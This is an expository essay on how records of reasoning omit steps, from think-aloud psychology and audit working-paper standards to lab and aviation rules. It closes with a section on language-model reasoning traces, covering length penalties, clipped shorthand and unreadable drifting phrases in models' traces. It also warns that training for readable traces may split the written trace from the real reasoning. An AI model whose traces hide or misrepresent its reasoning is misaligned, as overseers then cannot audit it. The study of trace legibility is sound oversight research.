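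Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report only what they are paying attention to or what they still remember of it. Attention can hold perhaps four familiar items. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from memory, so there are no intermediate steps to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer, and the person attends to intermediate results such as 315 (7 times 45), which they can report.

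Practice removes such intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run perhaps ten times faster but hides its intermediate steps. They cite a 1966 experiment by Dean and Martin in which people memorized three lists of paired items. After learning to connect A with B, and B with C, most people reported using B as a bridge when learning to connect A with C. A group that practised the last list for ten extra rounds reported this less often, presumably because they now went straight from A to C.

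People also leave out things they noticed. They tend to fall silent when a problem takes all their attention, so a gap can mark the hardest part of the work as well as the most routine. If the researcher waits until the end to ask about a gap, the person may have forgotten what they were thinking. The psychologist Karl Duncker warned in 1945 that a protocol is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits.

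According to Ericsson and Simon, people who simply voice their thoughts may work a little more slowly but think in much the same way. People who have to give reasons must attend to things they would otherwise ignore, which can change what they do. In one study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments took two or three times as long and seemed to weigh the evidence differently. An organization that makes its experts justify every step may therefore get a fuller record but also change how they work.

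Peter Smagorinsky, who works in Vygotsky's tradition, disputed the claim that plain thinking aloud leaves thought unchanged. He argued that putting thoughts into speech develops them further. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, replied by again separating thinking aloud from describing or explaining one's thoughts.

### Filling in the gaps

People thinking aloud speak in fragments, much as they do in notes to themselves. To interpret the fragments, researchers first work out the ways in which someone could do the task. For 17 × 45 these include:

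| Method | Numbers the person might mention on the way to 765 |
|---|---|
| 7 × 45 plus 10 × 45 | 315, 450 |
| 20 × 45 minus 3 × 45 | 900, 135 |
| 17 × 40 plus 17 × 5 | 680, 85 |

If someone mutters "three fifteen" and then "seven sixty-five", a coder (a person who classifies such remarks) can be fairly confident that the speaker added 450 without saying so. If the speaker says only "seven sixty-five", the coder can't tell which method they used, or whether they remembered the answer.

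In a medical example from Boshuizen and colleagues, a doctor read a patient's case from cards. The researchers had numbered the facts on the cards and sorted them into conditions that make a disease more likely, such as heavy drinking, and consequences of the disease, such as pain. When he read about the pain, the doctor mentioned the earlier pancreatitis, the possible drinking and the patient's mental problems, and thought of the pancreas and the liver. He added that the patient was less likely to have cancer "because of his age". The researchers turned this into a rule in which a list of findings, including an age of 38, made cancer less probable. The doctor hadn't said "38", which the researchers took from the first card.

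That is a safe inference, but it would hide a mistake. If the doctor had misremembered the patient's age as 28, the coded rule would still list it as 38. The coding also lost the order of the remarks. The doctor mentioned age last, but the coders' chain of linked facts puts it directly after the pain. This didn't matter to the researchers, who were counting types of link, but an auditor often needs to know what someone considered first.

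To check that the results don't depend on one person's reading, two coders can classify the same remarks separately. The share on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each of them marks 10 remarks out of 100 as mentioning biology, and only 3 of these are the same. They also agree that 83 remarks don't mention it, so they agree on 86 in all. But two people who each marked 10 remarks at random would agree on about 82. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

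κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

A high kappa shows that the coders agree on how to read the remarks, but they may both be wrong. Coders who work from the same analysis of the task tend to supply the same missing step, even if the person never took it. Some researchers reduce this risk by having coders judge each remark in isolation, but a remark like "because of his age" means little without its context.

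Researchers can also compare what people say with what they do. In a card-sorting experiment published in 1962, Verplanck and Oskamp reported that people rewarded for stating the right rule stated it, or one that usually gave the same result, on 92.8 per cent of trials but put the card in the right pile on only 76.8 per cent. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the study a year later and found that the experimenters' rules were ambiguous for some of the cards. People who were told the correct rule from the start misplaced just as many cards. When Dulany and O'Connell compared where each person put a card with the rule that person had just stated, they found only 11 mismatches in 34,408 trials, so the apparent contradiction came from the standard the investigators had used to judge the sorting.

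### Reasons people give afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised the best-known objection to trusting such reports. They argued that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgments and, when asked for a reason, supply a plausible one, much as an observer would.

In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, instead recalled picturing monkeys swinging from trees.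 Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by to choose the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs, and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

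Those figures also show how hard it is to prove any one student wrong. About half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without the word pairs, so for some of them the mother's detergent may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken, so their results can't show how often people misreport their reasons in general.

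Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked people for something they had never had in mind. A shopper who sees the stockings in one arrangement can't remember how another arrangement would have affected the choice. The questions also often came too late, or invited people to theorize. In Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it had described the idea as arriving all at once. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and some of their intermediate results, which is what thinking aloud records.

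The reply is convincing about thinking aloud, but it doesn't account for the people who confidently credited the twirling weight. It also leaves an auditor with a large gap, because reports made during the work are good evidence of what someone considered but weaker evidence of what determined the result. A shopper thinking aloud might truthfully say "this pair feels softer" even if position decided the choice. The researchers found the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, and no single shopper's transcript would have revealed it.

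### What written instructions omit

Sometimes nobody in the writer's field knows that a step is missing. In 1974 the British sociologist Harry Collins published a study of how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that operates at about atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970, and several British groups tried to copy it. Collins found that none succeeded using written sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

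Collins later described one of the missing details, which was that a wire between the capacitors and an electrode had to be short. The early builders didn't know that its length mattered. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser would get a short wire by accident, but someone who followed the circuit diagram could make every connection correctly, use a longer wire, and end up with a laser that didn't work. The original builders couldn't have mentioned this even if asked for a full account, just as whoever wrote the antimony recipe couldn't have told Principe about the quartz in the ore.

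Other gaps were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. A group whose laser had failed would have been unable to tell whether a rival had withheld a detail or nobody had noticed it. They at least knew from the failure that something was missing, whereas an auditor who reads a smooth account of a decision gets no such warning.

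Writers are also poor judges of how much others can recover. For a 1990 dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythm of well-known songs while listeners tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognize about half the songs, but listeners recognized 3 out of 120. Tapping removes the melody, so that success rate doesn't apply to written notes. The tappers' overconfidence is more relevant, because they could hear the tune in their heads and had trouble imagining the taps without it.

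Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment that found a milder version of the problem. People learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rule they were using, in about eight words on average. A week later, they sorted the items again using their written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. The writers' second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first sorts. The writers had evidently used some knowledge that they didn't write down and forgot within a week. Even so, all the sorts were fairly similar, so the short rules had preserved most of what mattered.

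### Automatic, skipped or concealed

Suppose a hospital pharmacist approves a drug that can build up dangerously in people with failing kidneys, and the record doesn't mention the patient's kidney function. She may have glanced at the blood test without thinking about it, as she does for every patient. She may not have checked. Or she may have seen a bad result, approved the drug anyway and kept quiet about it. The record is the same in all three cases, but an auditor should respond very differently to each.

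Asking her is worthwhile, but the wording matters. Ericsson and Simon note that a "yes" to a direct question about a step is weak evidence, because people can say it without remembering anything. It is stronger evidence if she mentions the blood test unprompted when asked to recall what she did for this patient. The auditor should ask soon, and should ask what happened before asking why, because a fluent explanation of why kidney function matters shows only that she knows it matters.

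Other evidence doesn't depend on her memory:

| | Log of who opened the blood test | Her doses for other patients with poor kidney function | Her notes on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | She opened it | Usually reduced | Omit normal results but tend to mention abnormal ones |
| Never taken | She didn't open it | Often not reduced, if this is a habit | Seldom mention kidney function |
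| Concealed | She opened it | Usually reduced | Mention abnormal results, which makes the silence here stand out |

The log distinguishes a skipped check from habit or concealment, unless a nurse read her the result over the phone. To tell habit from concealment, the auditor needs the blood test result. If it was normal, she had nothing to hide. If it was alarming, an expert would normally have noticed and written something, so the omission needs explaining. A message to a colleague about the result would be much stronger evidence of concealment.

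An auditor can also change a fact and see whether the decision changes. Schmidt and Boshuizen describe an experiment of this kind by Allen, Norman and Brooks, in which first-year medical students learned rules for diagnosing skin diseases and kept the rules in front of them. The students diagnosed an ambiguous test slide correctly 94 per cent of the time if they had practised on a similar-looking slide of the right disease, but only 38 per cent of the time if the similar-looking slide had shown a different disease. The rules were the same in both conditions, so many students must have been going by resemblance. They could still have cited a rule in a written explanation afterwards, even though the rule had not decided the diagnosis.

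An auditor could similarly test the pharmacist with prescriptions that are identical except for the patient's kidney function. If she lowers the dose whenever the kidneys are failing, she is using the blood test, whether or not she writes it down. But this shows only what she usually does, and she may behave differently if she knows someone is testing her. If the log for the day in question is missing, the auditor should record the check as unconfirmed, even if the pharmacist passes every test.

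## Rules that make records readable to a stranger

Some professions try to prevent gaps like the one in the pharmacist's record by telling people what to write and for whom. Financial auditing has the most explicit rule. Auditors check a company's accounts, publish an opinion on them, and keep working papers that record how they reached it. In this case the auditors write the record, and the outsider is whoever inspects it later.

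### The stranger's test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard, *AS 1215*, requires working papers from which an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The international standard, ISA 230, sets nearly the same test and also requires the papers to explain the significant judgements behind the conclusions. The Irish regulator, IAASA, publishes its own edition as *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2022).

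Suppose an auditor tests whether a company has recorded its sales in the right year, and writes "Q4 sales OK, LK". Her colleagues know what she usually does, so this may be enough for them. A stranger needs considerably more:

| What the stranger must learn | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Which items she checked | 30 invoices from the October–December sales journal: no. 452 and every 40th after it |
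| What she did | Compared the date on each invoice with the date the goods left the warehouse |
| What she found | 29 agreed. No. 812 (\$400) left on 3 January, so it belongs to the next year |
| What she concluded | Sales are in the right year, apart from one small error caused by a public holiday |
| Who did it and when | L. Kerr, 20 January. Reviewed by R. Shah, 24 January |

The first row follows an example in AS 1215. It is short, but anyone with the sales journal can pick out invoices 452, 492, 532 and so on, and repeat the test. The standard therefore allows short records, provided that a reader who took no part in the audit can work out the missing details.

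The stranger is still an expert. AS 1215 describes someone who has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry, and ISA 230 also requires practical experience. When the PCAOB consulted on its rule in 2003, some respondents argued that only a partner with many years' experience could follow all the work. The board did not accept that, but an ordinary shareholder would still find much of a compliant file opaque. Auditors can use the jargon of their trade freely, but they have to write out what happened on the particular job, because a reader could not work that out from general expertise.

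Both standards also let auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, and ISA 230 accepts that recording every judgement would be impracticable. The main exception is that AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions, along with records of how they settled disagreements in the team. But they may drop information that only looked contradictory until they obtained the full facts, so the file can support a conclusion without recording every mistake made in reaching it.

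### Why an explanation afterwards is not enough

Auditors whose working papers lack detail often offer to explain them. AS 1215 allows an oral explanation to clarify what is written, but if the team appears to have skipped a step, the firm needs other persuasive evidence that it did the work. If the step was to examine 30 invoices, for example, an email from the client enclosing them might help.

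The PCAOB's reasons, given in an appendix to *AS 1215* (2004), are that memories fade, staff leave, and activities are very hard to reconstruct months or years later. The experiments on people's explanations of their own choices suggest another reason, that someone who can't remember what they did may sincerely describe what they would normally have done.

The board first proposed a stricter rule, taken from California law, which presumed that undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could prove otherwise. Respondents objected that this might influence lawsuits, and that excluding oral explanations would make the presumption impossible to rebut. The board dropped the presumption but still required other evidence of the work.

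Auditors have not always understood this. In the *Journal of Accountancy* in 2017, Goldman, Landes and Mayes describe a partner who had no record of certain tests and argued that doing them was enough. Another auditor signed off the step "test participant eligibility" in a pension plan audit without recording any evidence. In a third case, the firm had not documented a required step, and the outside reviewer accepted its word that the work had met the standards.

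After a firm completes its audit file, it may add papers but not remove any, and each addition must carry a date, a name and a reason. A Federal Register (2024) notice cut the time that US firms have to complete the file from 45 days after the audit report to 14. Irish firms have 60 days. The shorter US deadline leaves less opportunity for improper changes. In 2016 the PCAOB's staff issued an alert about auditors altering papers in connection with inspections, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016).

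### Where the rule came from

Enron, the energy company behind the "Death Star" trades, collapsed in December 2001. That autumn, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded large quantities of Enron papers as a federal inquiry approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. That same month, the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted misstating its accounts by billions of dollars. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had all but disappeared.

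Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and required it to make auditors keep their work papers for at least seven years, "in sufficient detail to support the conclusions reached". The act also set heavy penalties for destroying records.

The stranger's test is older than these scandals. The PCAOB adapted it from the standard for government audits, where officials had long reviewed work they had taken no part in. Once the PCAOB began inspecting the auditors of listed companies, those auditors' papers also had outside readers. Writers left to themselves are slow to adapt to a new audience, as American doctors were when patients gained access to their notes. The auditors, however, had a rule to follow and an inspector who could tell them when their papers made no sense.

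### How often auditors fall short

Most published figures count audits in which the team lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the share at 46 per cent of inspected audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The 2024 rate was 20 per cent at the four largest firms and 61 per cent at firms outside the global networks that are inspected only every three years. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better than these rates suggest.

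The figures don't separate poor records from poor work, and to some extent they can't. Inspectors interview the team, but the PCAOB (2026) explains that they can see only what the auditors kept and what the company has published. When something is missing from the records, inspectors can't always tell whether the auditors skipped the work or didn't write it down. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) faults 6 of 64 audits for insufficient evidence without citing AS 1215, the audit documentation standard, for any of them.

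For the four largest firms together, the rate fell again in 2025, to 8 per cent. Individual rates ranged from 5 per cent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 13 per cent at KPMG, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the drop means audits improved. The earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14 and 17 per cent. Meanwhile, the government had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and firms can ask the board to remove findings before publication. The post admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret and an outsider can't tell from the published record how the inspectors reached their results.

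Better evidence about documentation comes from smaller firms. Other accountants check these firms' audits under a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Since 2014, specialists have reread the working papers for a sample of the audits after the first reviewer has finished. Goldman and colleagues report that one audit in four failed because of inadequate documentation.

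The rereading also shows that "experienced auditor" covers a wide range of readers, and a file that satisfies one may not satisfy another. In the random samples described in the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), specialists failed 47 of 85 audits in 2015, for faults of every kind, and the first reviewers had caught 26 of those. In 2024, with about a quarter of the sample still to come, specialists failed 16 of 53, and the first reviewers had caught 10. Both groups were experienced accountants who had no connection to the audits and read the same papers. Many of these audits were of specialized kinds, such as pension plans, so the first reviewers may have lacked knowledge that the specialists had.

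### Laboratory records

Laboratory rules focus more on when and how people write things down, and they too followed a scandal. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, tested drugs and pesticides on animals for many large manufacturers. Investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found an unexplained code, "TBD/TDA", in its raw data. They learned that TBD stood for "too badly decomposed" and marked animals that had rotted before anyone examined them. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three of the company's former managers of fraud.

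The FDA issued its rules on good laboratory practice in 1978. The section on conducting a study, 21 CFR 58.130, requires staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", and to date and sign or initial each entry on the day they make it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original visible, give a reason, and sign and date the change. Similar requirements apply to data that a person or an instrument enters into a computer.

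In the 1990s an FDA official, Stan Woollen, summarized such requirements in the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. If a technician jots a rat's weight on a paper towel and copies it into the notebook that evening, the towel is the original record, and throwing it away breaks the rule even if the copy is correct.

In these rules, "legible" mainly means that people can make out the writing and that it won't fade. A technician who wrote "TBD/TDA" in clear ink beside the entry for a decomposed rat, and signed and dated it at once, would meet all five ALCOA criteria, but an outsider would still need to ask what it meant. Other FDA rules partly make up for this by requiring a written protocol that sets out each study's methods and written procedures for the laboratory's routine work. An inspector can check a terse entry against these fuller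 documents.

The rules apply to animal and other non-clinical studies that support applications to the FDA, so they did not govern a university laboratory like Imanishi-Kari's. If she had followed them, investigators could have spent much less effort dating her pages. The rules would have helped them less in understanding her reasoning, because they require scientists to record reasons for changing an entry or departing from the protocol, but not for trusting one result more than another.

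### Aviation phraseology

Pilots and air traffic controllers have to be brief, because only one person can usefully talk at a time on a shared radio frequency. They are also often strangers with different first languages. The International Civil Aviation Organization therefore publishes standard phrases with fixed meanings. For instance, "roger" means "I have received all of your last transmission", but doesn't mean that the pilot agrees or will comply. A pilot who will comply says "wilco".

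Accidents prompted some of the wording. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s were on the same foggy runway in Tenerife. The co-pilot of one, a KLM flight, radioed words that sounded like "we are now at take-off". The controller apparently thought the plane was waiting in position, but it had already started to roll. It hit the other plane, and 583 people died. Under current rules, controllers and pilots say "take-off" only when giving, repeating or cancelling permission to take off. At other times they say "departure".

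Numbers need the same care. In 1989 a controller near Kuala Lumpur told a Flying Tiger cargo crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew heard "two" as "to", answered "four zero zero", and flew into a hill, killing all four people on board. The standard wording, "two thousand four hundred feet", would have prevented the confusion. Pilots also repeat important instructions so that the controller can correct mistakes, but this controller let the crew's mistake pass. Phraseology thus depends on both a shared key and a reply that the controller checks.

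The standard phrases cover routine instructions and the more common emergencies. When no phrase fits, crews have to use ordinary language, and the old problems return. In January 1990 an Avianca flight ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York, and 73 people died. The crew had asked for "priority" and said they were running out of fuel, but they never declared an emergency, a step that would have obliged the controllers to act.

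The phrases also omit reasons. A controller who says "Descend to flight level one two zero" to keep a crew clear of another aircraft doesn't mention that aircraft. The crew seldom needs to know the reason, but an accident investigator does and has to get it from radar data and interviews.

### What fuller records cost

Some of the accountants who responded to the PCAOB in 2003 feared that its rule would produce more paperwork without improving quality. Hospital records show how that can happen. Adam Rule and colleagues (2021) measured 2.7 million outpatient notes written at one American medical centre between 2009 and 2018. The median note grew from 401 words to 642, and the median share of a note repeated from the patient's previous note rose from 48 to 59 per cent. In 2018, staff typed only about 29 per cent of the text afresh, and the rest came from templates or copying.

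Multiplying these medians gives a rough idea of what the extra length contained:

| | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Words repeated from the last note | about 190 | about 380 |
| New words | about 210 | about 265 |

On this estimate, roughly three quarters of the additional words were repetition. Rule and colleagues did not test whether this changed how well readers understood the notes, and a repeated list of medicines can be useful to someone who opens only one note. But a reader who wants to know what changed since the last visit has to search through twice as much old text. If a doctor has copied "no chest pain" forward from March, the reader also can't tell whether anybody asked again in June. Expanding abbreviations or banning the worst ones would not solve either problem.

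Billing is one likely cause. During those years, American doctors' pay for a visit depended partly on how many elements of the history and examination they documented, so a template that listed them all was worth money whether or not a colleague read it.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a general argument about such incentives in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and much else. Inspectors could not watch all this work, so they increasingly relied on paperwork to check whether each organization had a system for controlling its own quality. Organizations then learned to produce records that inspectors could check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Staff may keep the paperwork separate from their real work, so good records reveal little about what they do.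 Or the paperwork may change the work itself, as people spend more time on whatever leaves a checkable trace. (Developers who train language models to write readable traces risk something similar.) When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing, so auditors rarely have to show that auditing works.

An episode at KPMG closely fits the first of Power's two patterns. Staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and revised the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid \$50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. The revised papers may well have been easier for a stranger to follow, but they were worse evidence of what the team had done before it signed its opinion.

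The usual reply to Power is that a flawed record is still better than none if someone can check it. Industrial Bio-Test's data were a disgrace, but "TBD/TDA" gave investigators something to ask about. Some evidence also suggests that inspection improves the work as well as the files. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom were in countries that blocked PCAOB inspections. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. These countries differ in other ways, and the comparison covers inspection as a whole, not just the documentation rule. Still, if inspected firms had only been tidying their papers, they would have had little reason to change their published warnings.

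How far Power's criticism applies depends a good deal on whether the inspector can check evidence outside the file. Someone who doubts the entry for invoice 812 could ask the haulier when it collected the goods. The PCAOB's inspectors have no direct access to the company's books, so they mostly have to judge whether the auditor's account of the test is complete and makes sense.

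## Shorthand in the reasoning of language models

Unlike an auditor's working papers, a language model's reasoning trace doesn't have to make sense to an inspector. The model has to generate the whole trace before it can answer, so a long trace keeps the user waiting and ties up expensive hardware. Developers therefore want shorter traces, and the most direct way to get them is to penalize length during training.

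### A price on every token

A length penalty turns the usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, into

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × length,

where length is the number of tokens the model wrote and λ is the price of one token. At λ = 0.005, writing 200 tokens costs as much as a correct answer earns.

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with this reward and tested it on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems.

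| Training steps | Correct | Average length | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 tokens | 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 tokens | 0.416 − 0.241 = 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 tokens | 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 |

The last column follows from the two before it. It leaves out a second training term that discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point.

The model's arithmetic accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points, which lowered its reward by 0.183, but it used 49 fewer tokens, which raised its reward by 0.245. The net effect was a gain of 0.062. If the per-token penalty λ had been below about 0.0037, the same changes would have lowered its reward.

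With this penalty on length, writing out any working could do little to raise the model's reward. Xie and colleagues trained another copy to give only the answer, and it got 21.2 per cent of the problems right. Its reward would have been about 0.2, roughly the same as that of the model that still wrote 29 tokens.

The model also wrote less on problems where brevity lowered the reward. On MultiArith, an easier set, accuracy fell from 97.8 to 83.9 per cent and length from 41.3 to 17.7 tokens. By the same formula, the average reward fell slightly, from about 0.77 to 0.75. The model had apparently learned to write less in general, rather than only where doing so raised the reward.

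Xie and colleagues use these results to argue against length penalties and for their own method, and they report only one value of λ. A lower value might have done less damage. The form of the penalty matters too. Under the formula above, a model that is likely to get a problem wrong maximizes its expected reward by keeping its response short. In the reward that Xie and colleagues used for their own method, longer correct answers receive less reward, but wrong answers receive none at any length.

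### Cutting hesitation first

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortened traces much further without losing accuracy. The method records the shortest correct solution the model has found so far for each training problem. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 if it is at most 10 per cent longer than that record, and 0.5 if it is longer than that. A wrong one earns nothing. The target gets stricter only after the model has met it.

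The researchers also varied what a correct but long answer earns. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion weights on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Reward for a correct but long answer | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| (before this training) | 81.0% | 4,636 tokens |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 tokens |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 tokens |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 tokens |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 tokens |

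The model could drop more than two thirds of its text and still do slightly better than before. But when a long correct answer earned no more reward than a wrong one, it learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong.

To find out what the model had cut, Bian and colleagues counted words that signal hesitation or a change of plan, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm". The number of these words fell by 78.8 per cent, while the number of steps fell by 63.1 per cent, from 218 to 81. The model therefore cut hesitation more sharply than the trace as a whole, much as directors in the tangram games dropped their self-corrections. But it also cut a lot of other text, which the count doesn't identify.

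Some of the lost expressions of hesitation would have been useful to an auditor, since a "Wait" can mark where the model identified a mistake or abandoned an approach. US audit rules require auditors to keep significant evidence against their conclusions, but a length penalty makes no exception for such evidence in a model's reasoning.

### Models in naming games

Artificial agents don't shorten their messages just because they use them often. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues trained two neural networks, a speaker and a listener, to develop a code from scratch for 1,000 items, some far more frequent than others. The networks gave the most frequent items the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added one, the frequent items got shorter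 messages.

Language models differ in that they first learn from human writing, which is full of shorthand. In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi used naming games like the tangram one to test whether this was enough to make several models shorten their own descriptions. The models could follow a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they did not shorten theirs unless the researchers gave them heavy-handed instructions, and even then only some did.

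Those models are now old, and models can learn the habit through training. In *Success and cost elicit convention formation for efficient communication* (2026), Saujas Vaduguru, Hua, Artzi and Daniel Fried reported that models learn to form short conventions with a partner when the training takes account of both successful communication and its cost. The experiment with "zop" had a similar result, since people reliably shortened the right name only when they were in a hurry and a partner had to understand them.

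### DeepSeek's clipped English

A reasoning trace from DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model from 2025, contains this kind of shorthand. The model's developers used a length penalty and rewarded it for keeping to one language. When it works on a long puzzle about the order of events named after animals, it begins in fairly complete sentences and becomes terser. It uses forms of "to be" less often, drops other verbs, and increasingly leaves out the space after a comma.

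Dropping a verb saves a token. The model's abbreviations often don't, as the names it gave the animals in one trace show:

| Name | Tokens | Short form | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A passage written in this style takes 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words are written out in full, so the style probably did not develop to save tokens.

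A likelier explanation is that the model is imitating the notes people write when they are thinking quickly, in which "Dg" does save writing or typing. Models' occasional lapses into Chinese support this. Most of the Chinese words make sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least"), but one trace has 也不知到 where it should have 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The last characters sound alike, so someone typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong one. The model presumably learned this error from text that people had typed.

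An experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also found that models include more unneeded steps in their reasoning when their training examples do. When the worked examples had no unneeded steps, 98.7 per cent of the model's traces had none. The share fell as low as 50.8 per cent when the examples were padded.

Imitation and the length penalty could both have had an effect. Three extra tokens in 92 would have increased the penalty very little, so training would have discouraged them only weakly. The penalty may have favoured note-like writing as a whole because dropping verbs saves tokens, and the wasteful abbreviations may have come with that style. The evidence comes from a few passages about one kind of puzzle, which is too little to show how much imitation and the penalty each contributed.

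An auditor with the whole trace can easily interpret DeepSeek's animal names, because the model defined each one before using it. Someone who sees only the last page would miss these definitions.

### Words that drift

Some traces from OpenAI's models are much stranger. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, found passages in GPT-5's reasoning that outsiders can't understand. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces one in which the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" come shortly before "Now final code steps". (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.) These are ordinary English words, so a reader can't look them up as abbreviations. The phrases might be coined terms or mean nothing.

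A milder kind of drift appears in text that models write for users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". A programmer could probably work out the meaning. The original wording is twice as long as the plain version, so pressure to be brief can't explain it.

The unreadable passages seem to contribute to the models' performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose, which found that the models performed considerably worse when these passages were removed. That result doesn't suggest that each odd word has a definable meaning. Removing the passages also makes the model continue from a kind of reasoning trace that was absent from its training, which could lower its score by itself.

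Sullivan and Koller tried to prove when such drift can occur. They measure it by comparing what a model writes with what people would write:

drift = average over problems of Σ P(t, a) log₂ [P(t, a) / π(t, a)].

Here P(t, a) is the probability that a person given the problem would write trace t and answer a, π(t, a) is the probability that the model would, and the sum covers every possible pair of trace and answer. Drift is zero if the two probabilities are equal for every pair, and large if the model almost never writes what people would.

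If the reward depends only on the answer, drift can grow without limit. The proof pairs the right answer to each problem with the trace that a person would be least likely to write. A model can gradually shift its probability towards these pairs, which increases its drift without bound and never lowers its reward. Training a model to copy worked solutions limits drift, because straying too far from the solutions increases its error. As Sullivan and Koller say, the proof doesn't show that answer-only training causes any drift.

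They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that readable traces may have to give way as models improve. The proof doesn't support that conclusion, because their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the traces. Suppose a question has two possible answers and people get it right 90 per cent of the time. A model writes its traces exactly as people do, but gets the answer right 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is

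0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.21 bits.

If the model improves to 99.99 per cent, its drift rises to about 0.86 bits, although its traces are still in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model writes the wrong reasoning a person would write and then gives the right answer, its words no longer mean what they did. That is a fair point about problems on which people usually reason badly, but on many problems they don't.

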